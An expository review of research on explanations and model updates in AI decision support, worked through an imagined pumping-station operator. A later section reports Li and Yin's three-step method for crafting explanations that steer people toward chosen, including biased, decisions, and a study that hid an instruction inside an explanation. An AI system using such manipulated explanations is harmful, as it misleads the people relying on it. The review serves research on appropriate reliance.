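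A language model can now produce an answer to "why is your advice different from last month's?", but it has nothing to base that answer on unless the system has stored last month's advice or can run the earlier version. A colleague at least remembers what she used to think, even if her account of why she changed her mind is unreliable.

### A better model and a worse team

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, introduced a measure of how far an update preserves what users have learned. They call it compatibility, and it is the share of the cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right. If h₁ is the old model, h₂ the new one and y the right answer for case x, then

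$$C = \frac{\text{number of cases with } h_1(x) = y \text{ and } h_2(x) = y}{\text{number of cases with } h_1(x) = y}$$

Suppose the vendor runs both versions of the shutdown model on 1,000 past cases in which the right advice is known.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

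The new model is better, with 93% right instead of 90%. Its compatibility is 850/900, or 94.4%.

Suppose an operator has learned exactly which 100 of 1,000 cases the old model gets wrong. She corrects those and accepts its advice in the other 900, so together they get all 1,000 right. After the update, she continues to check only the same 100 cases. The new model gets 80 of them right by itself, but she now accepts 50 new mistakes in the other 900. Together they get 950 right, although the model's own mistakes have fallen from 100 to 70.

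Few operators are that good, so suppose she catches a share r of the old model's errors. Before the update, she and the system get 900 + 100r cases right. Afterwards they get 930 + 20r, if she notices none of the new errors. The update makes them worse off whenever r is above 37.5%, and the loss grows with r, so the operators who had best learned the old model's errors lose the most.

A compatibility of 94.4% is close to the minimum for these two models. Even if all 70 of the new model's errors fell on cases that the old one got right, compatibility would be 92.2%. If the two models' errors were unrelated, it would be about 93%, the same as the new model's accuracy. A vendor who advertises "94% compatible" should therefore also give the new model's accuracy.

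Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of updates by having people work with an AI system over many rounds on CAJA, a platform the researchers had built to study human-AI teams. *Creating better AI partners*, Microsoft's summary of the research, reports that the researchers updated the system at round 75. When the update conflicted with what people had learned about the system, the team's performance got worse. According to Hatherley, performance eventually returned to its earlier level as people adjusted to the new version.

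Such a loss may be acceptable if it happens once every few years and mistakes have minor consequences. It is harder to accept if the vendor updates the system every month and the operator sees only a handful of shutdown recommendations between updates, because she might never finish learning one version before the next arrives.

Bansal and colleagues also examined three high-stakes classification tasks and found that ordinary retraining doesn't produce compatible updates. This makes sense, because training counts every error equally, whether it's an old one the operator knows about or a new one in a case where she has learned to trust the system.

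### Do people notice an update?

An operator who noticed a change could at least be more careful for a while, but car drivers sometimes discover a change only when the car does something dangerous. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023; published in 2025) opens with a Tesla driver who had to intervene when the car swerved towards the median on a highway after an update to its self-driving software in September 2023.

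To find out whether people notice less dramatic changes, Mohanty and colleagues recruited 252 participants online to identify people in photographs from the American Civil War. For each photograph, a face-recognition model searched a database and returned a ranked list of similar faces. Each participant did eight searches, each randomly using one of two Microsoft models, from 2017 or 2021, and was not told which. After every search but the first, participants judged whether it had used the same model as the previous one.

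With the researchers' settings, the older model returned 378 faces on average and the newer one only 20, and the newer one also found more of the correct matches. The screen showed participants the number of results for both searches when they made the comparison, but they were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance.

When the model had changed, participants noticed 57.0% of the time, and when it hadn't, they correctly said so only 38.4% of the time. They therefore reported a change in 61.6% of the cases where there was none, slightly more often than when there was one. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that people were better at detecting a change than the absence of one, but participants seem to have had a general tendency to answer "different" rather than any ability to detect an update.

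The model's apparent accuracy in each search influenced the participants' judgement. The number of results and the waiting time, which the researchers had varied deliberately, had no detectable effect. Judging a model by its apparent accuracy is risky because one search may be harder than the next. One participant thought the model must be the same because it had found the same two matches as before.

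These participants had only just met the system, and most of their searches used a new photograph, so they had little chance to form a mental model that an update could contradict. An operator with months of experience would be more likely to have one. On the other hand, participants knew that the model might change and had to answer a question about it after every search, while an operator on a night shift gets no such prompt.

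A change in the explanations might alert the operator. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) tested this in three experiments, with usable answers from 361, 394 and 412 people. Participants made 30 yes/no judgements with the help of a model. For each one, they saw the model's prediction and the two inputs that had contributed most to it, according to SHAP. After 15 judgements, the researchers told everyone that the model was being updated and had them wait.

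The updated models all gave the same predictions for the remaining 15 cases, but different groups saw different explanations. In one group, the explanations highlighted the same two inputs that the old model's explanations would have. In the second group, one of the two inputs was usually different, and in the third group, both usually were. Any difference between the groups would therefore come from the explanations, not the predictions.

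In the first experiment, people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject few of them knew much about. In the other two, they judged whether borrowers would repay a loan, and most people have some idea of what matters for repayment. In one loan experiment, the old model's explanations highlighted inputs that seemed irrelevant, such as the borrower's state or the month of the loan, and the new model's highlighted sensible inputs, such as income and credit score. In the other, it was the reverse.

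People could notice that the explanations had changed, but mainly if they had learned the old model's patterns. Only 98 of the 361 people in the mushroom experiment answered all three questions about those patterns correctly.

The new explanations had no reliable effect on how often people followed the model's advice, but in the loan experiments they did affect how people said they felt about it. When both inputs changed from irrelevant to sensible, satisfaction rose by 0.38 standard deviations compared with the group whose explanations stayed the same. When they changed from sensible to irrelevant, satisfaction fell by 0.39. Stated trust moved in the same directions, by 0.27 and 0.20, though these two changes could be due to chance. Among people who had learned the old patterns, trust shifted more clearly, by about half a standard deviation each way.

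So an update that makes the charts look more like an engineer's reasoning may please the operator, whether or not the advice has improved. Wang and Yin also found that the more people thought the explanations had changed, the more accurate they believed the new model to be. They suggest this is because people are used to new versions of products being better. An operator who thought this way could become less careful after an update, when she needed to be more so.

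Changed explanations may still affect reliance in other conditions. The advice was the same in every group and nobody learned whether it was correct, so participants had little reason to follow it more or less often than before. The experiment can't show whether a strange new chart would have made people more cautious if the advice had got worse. The explanations were also much simpler than those usually found in practice, and the changes to them were much more obvious.

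### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to explain the change itself. Hatherley proposes using what philosophers call bi-factual explanations, which say why one thing happened in one real case and something else happened in a similar real case. Here, such an explanation would say why the current version advises a stop on tonight's readings when the previous version did not on similar readings. Researchers have paid little attention to producing explanations of this kind.

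*Delta-Audit* (2025) describes one attempt, which compares the attributions from two versions of a model and relates the differences to changes in the outputs. The text contains a leftover citation code from a chatbot, so it would be unwise to rely on its results until somebody has checked them. The method also has the weaknesses of attributions. For the pump model, on a night when both readings are high, subtracting the old chart from the new one gives zero for both temperature and vibration, although the two versions treat a hot motor completely differently. Hatherley adds that such explanations would only approximate the real change, might make people overconfident and would give a busy operator more to read.

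A simpler way to contrast two versions is to run both on the station's past readings and list the cases where their advice differs. In the example with 1,000 cases, the list would contain 130 cases, of which 80 would be corrected errors and 50 new errors. If most of the new errors came just after a pump had started, an engineer could tell the operator so in one sentence. She would then know enough to adjust, though not why the model changed. The vendor would have to keep the old version, and somebody would have to establish the right answer in each disputed case. The comparison would also miss any situation that isn't in those readings.

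Ongoing change reports take less work. Hatherley suggests "update cards" that list new accuracy figures, changes in the training data, and new limits and biases. Developers often neglect to revise their documentation after an update, so even this would be an improvement. But a card can easily be too general. "Accuracy has risen from 90% to 93%" would be true of the pump model, but it would encourage the operator to relax in the very cases where she now has to watch it. And if the system changes every other day, nobody will have time to write or read the cards.

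The vendor could also train the new model to be compatible with the old one. Bansal and colleagues do this by penalising new errors. In a simple version, the training program minimises

$$\text{error on all cases} + \lambda \times \text{error on cases the old model got right}$$

With λ at zero, this is ordinary training. As λ rises, training penalizes the new model more heavily for errors on cases the old model got right. This usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and Bansal and colleagues show that the vendor can choose how much accuracy to give up.

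Suppose this gives the vendor a second candidate for the pump model. It is right in only 915 of the 1,000 cases instead of 930, but it makes just 5 new errors, a compatibility of 99.4%. An operator who corrects every old error would get 995 cases right with this candidate, compared with 950 with the more accurate one. If she catches a share r of the old errors, she would get 915 + 80r right, which is the better result whenever r is more than a quarter. Once she had learned the errors of either version, though, the more accurate one would leave her less to correct. If the vendor keeps choosing compatible updates, the system could end up much less accurate than it might have been.

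Compatibility is also hard to measure where nobody knows the right answer. Hatherley's example is sepsis, for which doctors have no agreed definition or test. At the pumping station, a mechanic can open a pump the operator stopped, but nobody opens the pumps that kept running, so the vendor will know less about missed warnings than about the warnings the system gave.

Hatherley thinks that until these remedies improve, a model simple enough to read directly may often be the best choice in high-stakes work, even if it is somewhat less accurate. An operator could then see that the limit for vibration had moved from 7 mm/s to 6.5. This works if the update changes only a few numbers. But retraining can also produce a decision tree with quite different branches, and she would then have to work out for herself on which nights the old and new trees give different results.

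The remaining option is to schedule updates and retrain the operators along with the system. The vendor would release changes together, perhaps twice a year, and each operator would practise on the new version before using it on a shift. Practice would be most useful on cases where the old and new versions disagree, since an operator could practise on hundreds of ordinary nights without meeting one. According to Microsoft's summary, more compatible updates would also reduce the retraining that users need, so the two remedies work well together.

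Besides taking staff time, this causes delay, and the old model stays in service while its surroundings change. In Ozechi's results, retrained fraud models had F1 scores 6% to 10% higher than the original model's, though they also got worse over time. As a rough guide, then, waiting a few months would have made fraud detection somewhat worse, but not by much, whereas the same wait could ruin the motor of a pump with a newly fitted sensor.

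Scheduled releases are also of little use if the system changes between them. A vendor can freeze a model's parameters for six months while the system keeps adding notes about dismissed alarms to its input. For the operator to know when her system changes, the schedule would have to cover those notes too. She would also need to be able to see the notes and delete any that are wrong.

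## Do explanations lead people to rely on the system at the right times?

An explanation might help the operator judge the system's current advice even if it doesn't help her predict what the system will advise next. For example, if a chart shows that the system is advising her to stop a pump because of a sensor she knows is loose, she can leave the pump running. Much of the hope for explanations in decision-making rests on cases like this, where the operator can tell good advice from bad by whether the reasons for it make sense to her.

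Researchers can test this by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong, with or without explanations, and counting how often they follow it. Participants don't have to predict what the system will do.

### Two measures of reliance

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) measures reliance by having participants decide once by themselves, see the system's advice and decide again. It counts only the cases where the advice contradicts the first decision. If an operator already thinks a bearing is failing and the system agrees, she would have stopped the pump anyway, so her decision doesn't show whether she relied on it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore see a flaw in the more obvious measure, which is how often people agree with the system when it is right and disagree when it is wrong.

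Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people whose first answer is wrong switch to the AI's answer when it is correct. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often people whose first answer is right keep it when the AI's advice is wrong.

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases where the person switches to correct advice}}{\text{cases where the person starts wrong and the advice is right}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases where the person resists wrong advice}}{\text{cases where the person starts right and the advice is wrong}}$$

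Someone with perfect judgement would score 100% on both. Someone who always obeys the system scores 100% on RAIR and 0% on RSR.

Suppose the operator and her system disagree on 60 nights. The system is right on 40 of them and she is right on the other 20. The table compares what she does with and without a chart explaining the system's advice.

| | Without the chart | With the chart |
|---|---|---|
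| Switches to correct advice (RAIR) | 30 of 40 (75%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Resists wrong advice (RSR) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Follows the system | 36 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Makes the right final decision | 44 of 60 | 44 of 60 |

She makes the right decision on 44 nights with or without the chart, because it prevents six errors and causes six others. The vendor could still truthfully report that the chart made her follow the system a third more often.

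The result depends on the mix of nights. The chart raises RAIR by 15 points and lowers RSR by 30, so she breaks even only when the system is right in two-thirds of their disagreements. If it were right in 50 of the 60, the same change in her behaviour would give her 4.5 more correct decisions on average. If it were right in only 30, she would make 4.5 fewer. An experiment with a very accurate system can therefore make an explanation look useful when it only makes people defer more. An update that changes the mix could also make a previously good habit harmful.

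The measures have other limits. They count all mistakes equally, although the operator might accept six unnecessary call-outs to save six motors. They also leave out the nights when she and the system make the same mistake, such as when both judge a failing pump to be healthy. Sometimes nobody could do well on both measures. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if a system's errors follow no pattern, people can't tell its good advice from bad and should follow whichever is right more often, the system or themselves. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, describes these two measures as one of three main approaches and finds little research on whether any of the three is valid across fields.

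### What the experiments found

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Everyone saw a model's verdict on 16 reviews, and for half of the participants, LIME also highlighted the words that had influenced each verdict. The researchers picked the reviews so that the model was wrong on half of them.

With the highlighting, RAIR rose from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. RSR fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which could easily be chance. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that people weren't just following the model more often, since that would also have lowered RSR significantly. The experiment was too small to support that conclusion, because given the random variation in the results, the true fall in RSR could have been as large as 10 points, about the same as the gain in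 RAIR. Neither group's final decisions were significantly more accurate than the ones people had made alone.

A much larger experiment found that the gains and losses from explanations nearly cancelled, as they do for the operator. Gagan Bansal, who also led the research on compatible updates, and his colleagues noticed that earlier studies favouring explanations had used systems far more accurate than the people they advised. In one, people working alone correctly spotted 51% of fake reviews, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. Leaving the decisions to the AI would have given the best results, even though explanations seemed to help people.

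*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) matched the AI's accuracy to that of an average person. Its 1,626 participants judged the sentiment of beer and book reviews or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. On every task, people with AI advice outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. But they did no better with explanations than with only the AI's answer and its confidence. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, with little net change.

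In a pilot study, people overrelied on the AI less when the highlighting also showed words that counted against the AI's answer. Bansal and colleagues therefore tried an adaptive design, which explained only the AI's answer when the AI was confident and also explained the alternative when it wasn't. The design did not significantly improve people's final decisions.

More recent studies have mostly found the same tendency to follow advice whatever its quality. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people assessed used-car prices with advice that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations made their decisions more accurate, but only because people followed the advice more, whether it was right or wrong. Following advice more often can be enough to raise accuracy when the advice is usually right.

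The effect was worse in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026), where explanations made a difference only when the advice was bad. In the study, 218 people used a CV and an algorithm's score to rate how well each of six job applicants suited a post. The score was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five facts about the applicant, such as English skills and final grade, had affected the score.

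Participants noticed the inaccurate scores to some extent, since their own ratings were on average 27 points away from those scores and 15 points away from the accurate ones. But people who saw the charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than people who didn't, while for accurate scores the charts made no detectable difference. Hunsicker and colleagues had hypothesized that charts would help people spot the errors. They found the opposite in an exploratory analysis, so the result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

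The type of explanation may matter, although the results conflict. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included similar past cases gave a higher RAIR than those that only highlighted features, but a lower RSR than no explanation. The size of both effects is very uncertain, and the fall in RSR is somewhere between 1% and 25%. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, on tables and texts, in which examples were the only explanations that improved people's performance. With highlighted features, people did worse than the control group on one of the two tasks.

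*Does More Advice Help?* (2024), a study of second opinions, cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference in people's performance between AI advice with and without explanations. That result could mean that explanations do nothing, or that they help when the advice is good and harm about equally when it is bad. The individual experiments make the second possibility more likely.

A broader meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which Mishra and colleagues cite, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. People can still benefit from the advice under this standard. If someone improves from 60% to 70% with the help of a system that scores 80%, the person has gained, but the result counts as a loss because the system would have done better alone. The operator's employer may therefore sometimes do better to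 let either the operator or the system decide alone, whichever performs better.

### Why a chart can make bad advice more convincing

Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that people may treat the presence of an explanation as evidence that a system is trustworthy, whatever the explanation contains. Their participants rated their understanding of the algorithm higher when they had charts (3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.58 without), but the charts didn't help them notice errors.

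Another study, which presented the same information in different forms, supports this. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a decision, saw advice that was right in 11 of 15 cases, and decided again. One group saw no explanations, while the others saw how much each fact had contributed to the advice, shown as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or a paragraph of text.

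When the advice contradicted people's first choice, their odds of switching to it were 6.5 times as high with the paragraph as with no explanation, and 4.9 times as high with the bar chart. Highlighting had no clear effect. If people had been weighing the content, the three forms should have been about equally persuasive.

Across all groups, participants switched to the advice 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. But among those who read the paragraphs, people with no experience of AI switched 77% of the time when the advice was right and 73% when it was wrong, compared with 51% and 37% for people with experience. These are descriptive comparisons of small groups, but they suggest that an articulate explanation could be riskiest for a newly hired operator.

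People can also mistake agreement between parts of a system for proof that it is right. The used-car AI in the study by Mishra and colleagues combined an assessment based on photographs with one based on the car's specifications, and some participants could see both. They followed the advice more when the two agreed, even though the researchers had made sure it was no more likely to be right in those cases. They took no notice when the two disagreed. At the pumping station, two vibration sensors on the same loose bracket would also agree, and could be equally reassuring.

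People often don't read explanations closely. In one explanation, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants who saw that explanation missed the instruction. The test was harsh because the case was easy and the advice matched everyone's first choice, and participants generally spent about half as long on advice that agreed with them. They weren't careless, since the advice raised their accuracy from 65.5% to 72.3%, roughly the accuracy of the AI itself.

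### The cost of checking

It can be quite reasonable not to study an explanation. Checking advice takes time, and it pays only if it is likely enough to prevent a costly mistake. Let p be the operator's estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal the error, L the cost of acting on wrong advice and c the cost of checking. She should check when

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

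Suppose stopping a healthy pump loses the station the equivalent of 300 minutes of work, and a check would reveal 80% of the errors.

| What is on her screen | Her estimate that the advice is wrong | Expected saving from a check | Time a check takes | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 10% | 24 minutes | 20 minutes | Yes |
| Advice and a reassuring chart | 5% | 12 minutes | 20 minutes | No |
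| Advice and a chart that tells her which sensor to inspect | 5% | 12 minutes | 3 minutes | Yes |

The reassuring chart makes the operator think the advice is less likely to be wrong, but it is wrong as often as before, so she skips checks she should make. The chart that directs her to one sensor reassures her just as much, but it makes checking so easy that she still does it.

This account suggests other ways to reduce overreliance. The employer could raise the stakes for the operator personally, though she might then check everything and lose time in a real emergency. Or the system could make her think before she can accept its advice, which researchers call cognitive forcing. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), whose experiment Spillner and colleagues summarize, compared three cognitive forcing designs with ordinary explanations. In one design, people had to make their own decision before they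 saw the AI's. The forcing designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants liked them less.

An operator who has already examined the readings and written down "keep running" has done most of the checking, but she may become attached to her own answer. In the drop-out study, people who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to switch, and Spillner and colleagues wonder whether deciding first reduces overreliance only by making people reject good advice as well. Deciding first also takes time that she may not have during an incident.

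To calculate RAIR and RSR, researchers have to ask people for a decision before showing them the advice, which is itself one of the forcing designs. The participants who judged hotel reviews and student records may therefore have resisted bad advice better than an operator who sees the advice straight away would.

### When an explanation makes an error easy to find

An explanation should reduce overreliance if it lets people find an error with much less effort than doing the whole task themselves. Suppose the screen shows that the system advises a stop because the vibration sensor on pump 2 has read above 7 mm/s for ten minutes. The operator can hold a portable meter against the pump, and if it reads 3 mm/s, she knows the sensor is faulty without needing to understand the model. If the screen shows only that vibration contributed 0.25 to the score, she has nothing to compare that number with.

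The evidence is partly indirect. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which people's reliance depended more on whether they could verify a claim than on whether they had an explanation. They also cite a study in which contradictions within an explanation made people rely less specifically on wrong answers. Contradictions are among the easiest errors to verify because the reader needs no outside information to see them.

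*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes between using an AI's explanations and using the evidence behind them. Participants who used the explanations more often in their decisions tended to report relying more on the system, while those who used the evidence more often tended to report relying on the system less. Both relationships were weak, and they may only mean that sceptical people are more likely to check the evidence. Still, an operator probably needs a link from the chart to the raw readings at least as much as she needs the chart.

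The job-applicant experiment is consistent with this account, because its charts made errors little easier to find while still making the algorithm look more competent. The charts did contain checkable errors. In one, the final grade counted heavily against the applicant, although the CV showed that it was above average. But to use the chart, participants had to compare five bars with a CV and judge how much each fact ought to count, and no single observation would have shown whether the score was wrong. They could also see from the CV alone that a score was much too low.

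Even an easy check finds only some kinds of error. If the operator confirms that the vibration is 9 mm/s, she has ruled out a faulty sensor. But the advice could still be wrong, even if every fact in the explanation is true, because the system has no data about the contractor drilling into the floor beside the pump. She is more likely to catch this error by walking over to the pump than by studying the chart.

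An explanation of how a model reached its answer also doesn't show how often such answers are right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) shows why this matters by separating two kinds of loss: those from relying on a system too much or too little overall, and those from being unable to tell when it is likely to do better than the person using it. In a reanalysis of an earlier experiment, people who were told the model's accuracy and people who saw heat maps, which relate the model's advice only to its input, had similar losses from their overall level of reliance. But the people who knew the accuracy were better at telling when to follow the model.

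Telling people what makes a system fail may also help. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study, with its analysis plan published in advance, in which 418 people in the UK judged how far to trust an AI that classified photographs of skin lesions. For each of 15 cases, they saw a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a score for the reliability of the prediction, and a saliency map. Before they began, five groups received different information. One group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the AI's output a great deal, even though the lesion was the same.

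Only this warning reliably affected how closely people's trust in each case matched the AI's performance, and only on some measures of performance. Most of the clear differences were between people who received the warning and the group that received the least information. People who saw examples of good and bad predictions without the warning did not differ clearly from either group, so the effect of the warning by itself is uncertain.

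The set of cases people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well their case-by-case trust was calibrated, compared with about 3% for what they had been told. But Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that people's trust became better calibrated as they went through the 15 cases. Participants also gave nearly identical ratings for trust, trustworthiness and accuracy, which suggests they were reporting one general impression three times. The study measured only these ratings, so it can't show whether the warning would have changed anyone's decision to see a doctor.

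### Explanations that are wrong or chosen to persuade

A wrong explanation can do harm even when the advice is correct. Suppose a bearing on pump 2 is failing and the system rightly advises a stop, but the chart shows temperature as the main reason. The operator knows the pump room is hot tonight, so she may dismiss the advice, which lowers her RAIR. Or she may stop the pump but send the mechanic to the cooling system, leaving the bearing unrepaired. She may also conclude that the system gives temperature a lot of weight, and misjudge its advice for months. The two measures would miss these last two harms because her decision to stop the pump counts as correct. Mishra and colleagues cite two studies in which imperfect explanations misled people.

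Somebody could also choose explanations to influence decisions. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, showed how to do this in three steps, without any access to the AI that gives the advice. Their four tasks were predicting people's income, predicting whether defendants would reoffend, detecting bias in text, and detecting toxic language in text.

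1. Record how people decide when they see a case, the AI's advice and an explanation made of a number for each feature. Li and Yin used 272 participants.
2. Train a small neural network on these records to predict a person's decision. It was right 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the task.
3. Start with random numbers as the explanation and adjust them until the network predicts the decision one wants. The numbers must still add up in favour of the AI's actual advice, so that the explanation doesn't look inconsistent.

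Li and Yin first acted as an attacker, trying, for example, to make people predict high incomes for men and low incomes for women, or reoffending for black defendants and not for white ones. Everyone received the same advice from the AI. In three of the four tasks, people who saw the manipulated explanations made significantly more unfair decisions than people who saw LIME or SHAP explanations. Participants rated the manipulated explanations no differently from the LIME and SHAP ones for transparency or usefulness.

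The researchers then used the same method to improve people's decisions. They combined the AI's answer with people's independent judgements, and chose explanations that would push people towards the combined answer. The combination gave better decisions than either source alone. Accuracy was significantly higher than with LIME and SHAP in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, detecting toxic language, people were already right more than 80% of the time. Again, participants didn't rate the manipulated explanations differently.

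People thus made better decisions with numbers that didn't describe the model than with explanations meant to describe it. In effect, Li and Yin gave people a second opinion presented as an explanation of the AI's reasoning.

The vendor of the pump system could do the same, because its logs already contain the readings, the charts and every decision the operator made after seeing them. It might do so to stop her from rejecting good advice, or to reduce the call-outs it pays for under a warranty. She couldn't tell from the charts which aim the vendor had. If the vendor has a second opinion about when she should overrule the system, it could show her that opinion and label it as a second opinion. Li and Yin didn't test whether people would follow it as readily.

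## How have explanation interfaces for operators been evaluated?

Most participants in the experiments so far saw one case, one piece of advice and one explanation at a time. An operator's display may show four pumps, the reservoir level, several alarms and the system's advice all at once. To learn whether explanations help in that setting, researchers have to test whole interfaces, preferably with professional operators.

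### What a display can show

Researchers who study operators use the term situation awareness for a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. Chen, Procci and colleagues applied the idea to automated systems, which they call agents, in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory. Their model, called SAT, sorts what an agent's display can show into three levels.

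| Level | What the display shows | At the pumping station |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's current state, aim and plan | "Filling the reservoir with pumps 1 and 3" |
| 2 | Its reasoning | "Keeping pump 2 off because its vibration is high" |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how sure it is | "Pump 4 will probably start at about 6:10 (80%)" |

Attribution charts and rules belong to level 2, and the operator has to work out for herself what they imply about the next few hours. Only level 3 gives her a forecast directly. The forecast comes from the version of the system running now, so an update doesn't make it outdated, although it can make her memory outdated. But a loose vibration sensor would spoil both the forecast and the advice, because they use the same readings.

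Sometimes level 1 matters most. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) discusses the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. Boeing assumed the software was fail-safe and left it out of the crew manual and the pilots' transition training. In two fatal accidents, a faulty sensor triggered the software, and the pilots had no way to see that it was acting. An explanation of the software's reasoning could not have helped them until they knew what was moving the aircraft.

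Showing operators everything doesn't work either, because it would overwhelm them. Skraaning and colleagues point out that electronic stability control in cars corrects skids without telling the driver anything and saves thousands of lives a year.

### A dashboard or a conversation

Language models have made it possible to replace a screen of charts with a system that answers questions. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) compared the two in a trial. The 57 participants checked alerts from a machine-learning model that detects cyberattacks on drones. The researchers call them operators, but the participants had to have experience with AI, which is not the same as experience protecting drones.

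Each person checked the same 20 alerts after the event, deciding once before and once after using the interface. The model was right about 14 of them and wrong about six. One group saw only the model's verdict. A second group had a dashboard with SHAP values, counterfactuals, charts of how the model's output generally varied with each input, and a tool for changing an input and running the model again. The third group could get the same information by asking questions in ordinary English. A Llama language model chose a tool for each question and put the result into prose.

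The table gives the average for each group, including the two reliance measures from the previous section.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched to correct advice (RAIR) | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Resisted wrong advice (RSR) | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Made the right final decision | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both interfaces made people more accurate than the verdict alone did, but neither clearly did better than accepting every verdict, which would have given 70% accuracy. People using the interfaces averaged 74% and 71%, and with 19 people in each group, each average could be off by about five points.

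When the model was wrong, people in the conversation group who had first answered correctly gave up that answer about nine times in ten. That figure rests on few cases, because the model gave only six wrong verdicts and RSR counts only those where the person had started out right. Nguyen and colleagues tested for differences among all three groups together, so it is uncertain whether the conversation was really worse than the dashboard. The test statistic they report for RSR, 38, looks nearly four times too large for 57 people with the spread of scores they give. A value of 10 would still be significant, but somebody should check the calculation.

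Participants rated the conversation slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 against 3.90) and trusted the two about equally (4.23 and 4.20). The researchers suspect that a coherent story made the verdict easier to accept, while the dashboard kept the raw data visible. They propose that when the model's confidence is low, future systems should require people to check its claim against a chart before confirming it. This could help if a model tends to be less confident when it is wrong, but it would have done little in their own trial, because they deliberately picked alerts for which the model's confidence did not indicate whether it was correct.

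Both interfaces let people run the model on altered readings, which Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead of attributions. These reruns can't establish whether the model is right about the attack, and people with either interface resisted wrong verdicts less often than people with neither.

### Whether showing more helps

The conversation and the dashboard presented the same content in different forms, whereas experiments on the SAT model vary the content, usually by adding one level at a time. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had participants act as an operator commanding several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a best plan and a second-best one. Each participant completed eight missions at each level of transparency.

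According to figures quoted by the National Academies committee, adding the agent's reasoning raised correct use of its advice by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding the third level raised correct use by only another 2%, but correct rejection by another 14%. So the third level mostly helped people catch bad plans, which attribution charts have tended not to do. Mercado and colleagues describe the addition as uncertainty information, so the gain can't safely be credited to the forecasts alone, because showing people that the agent may be wrong gives them a reason to check its plan whatever the forecast.

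Chen, Barnes and colleagues, who developed the model, write that operators' performance improved consistently across their studies as agents became more transparent. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed much of the same research and concluded that it was not enough to validate the model. Performance and trust only sometimes rose as predicted, and the evidence on situation awareness was sparse and the effects weak. They also found that designers had put the same kind of information at different levels in different displays. Because one laboratory's level 2 may be another's level 3, it is hard to tell from a result for "level 3" what information to put on the operator's screen.

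A broader review gives qualified support to transparent displays. van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched two decades of research, screened 1,575 papers and found 17 experiments that met their criteria. The oldest was from 2014. The results depended on what people had to do:

- In six experiments, people accepted or rejected an agent's proposals. Transparency usually helped them tell good proposals from bad ones, and none of these experiments found a change in workload.
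- In five, people supervised an automated system and took over when necessary. Most of the results were moderately positive, though one part of a nuclear study went the other way.
- In six, people only watched. The benefits were unclear, partly because hardly any of these experiments measured performance.

The pump operator does the first of these jobs when the system advises a shutdown. If the system ran the station by itself, she would do the second job on a busy night and something close to the third on a quiet night. Evidence is most limited for this last case.

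One of the supervision experiments tested a very modest forecast fairly directly. People watched a robot follow a track and put it back when it strayed. Some received messages that described only what the robot had detected and what it was doing in response, such as turning left because of an obstacle on the right. For others, the messages added that the turn was meant to avoid a collision. The longer messages did not improve situation awareness, and people reported more workload, apparently because they had more to read. Anyone could have guessed why the robot was turning, so the forecast added almost no information. At the station, the message "pump 2 will stop if you accept this advice" would be equally pointless.

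### Trials with people who do the job

Twelve of the 17 experiments used people without relevant expertise, mostly students and local residents. Van de Merwe and colleagues count four that used experts, but the experts in two of those were car drivers. That leaves one experiment with airline pilots and one set of experiments with nuclear operators.

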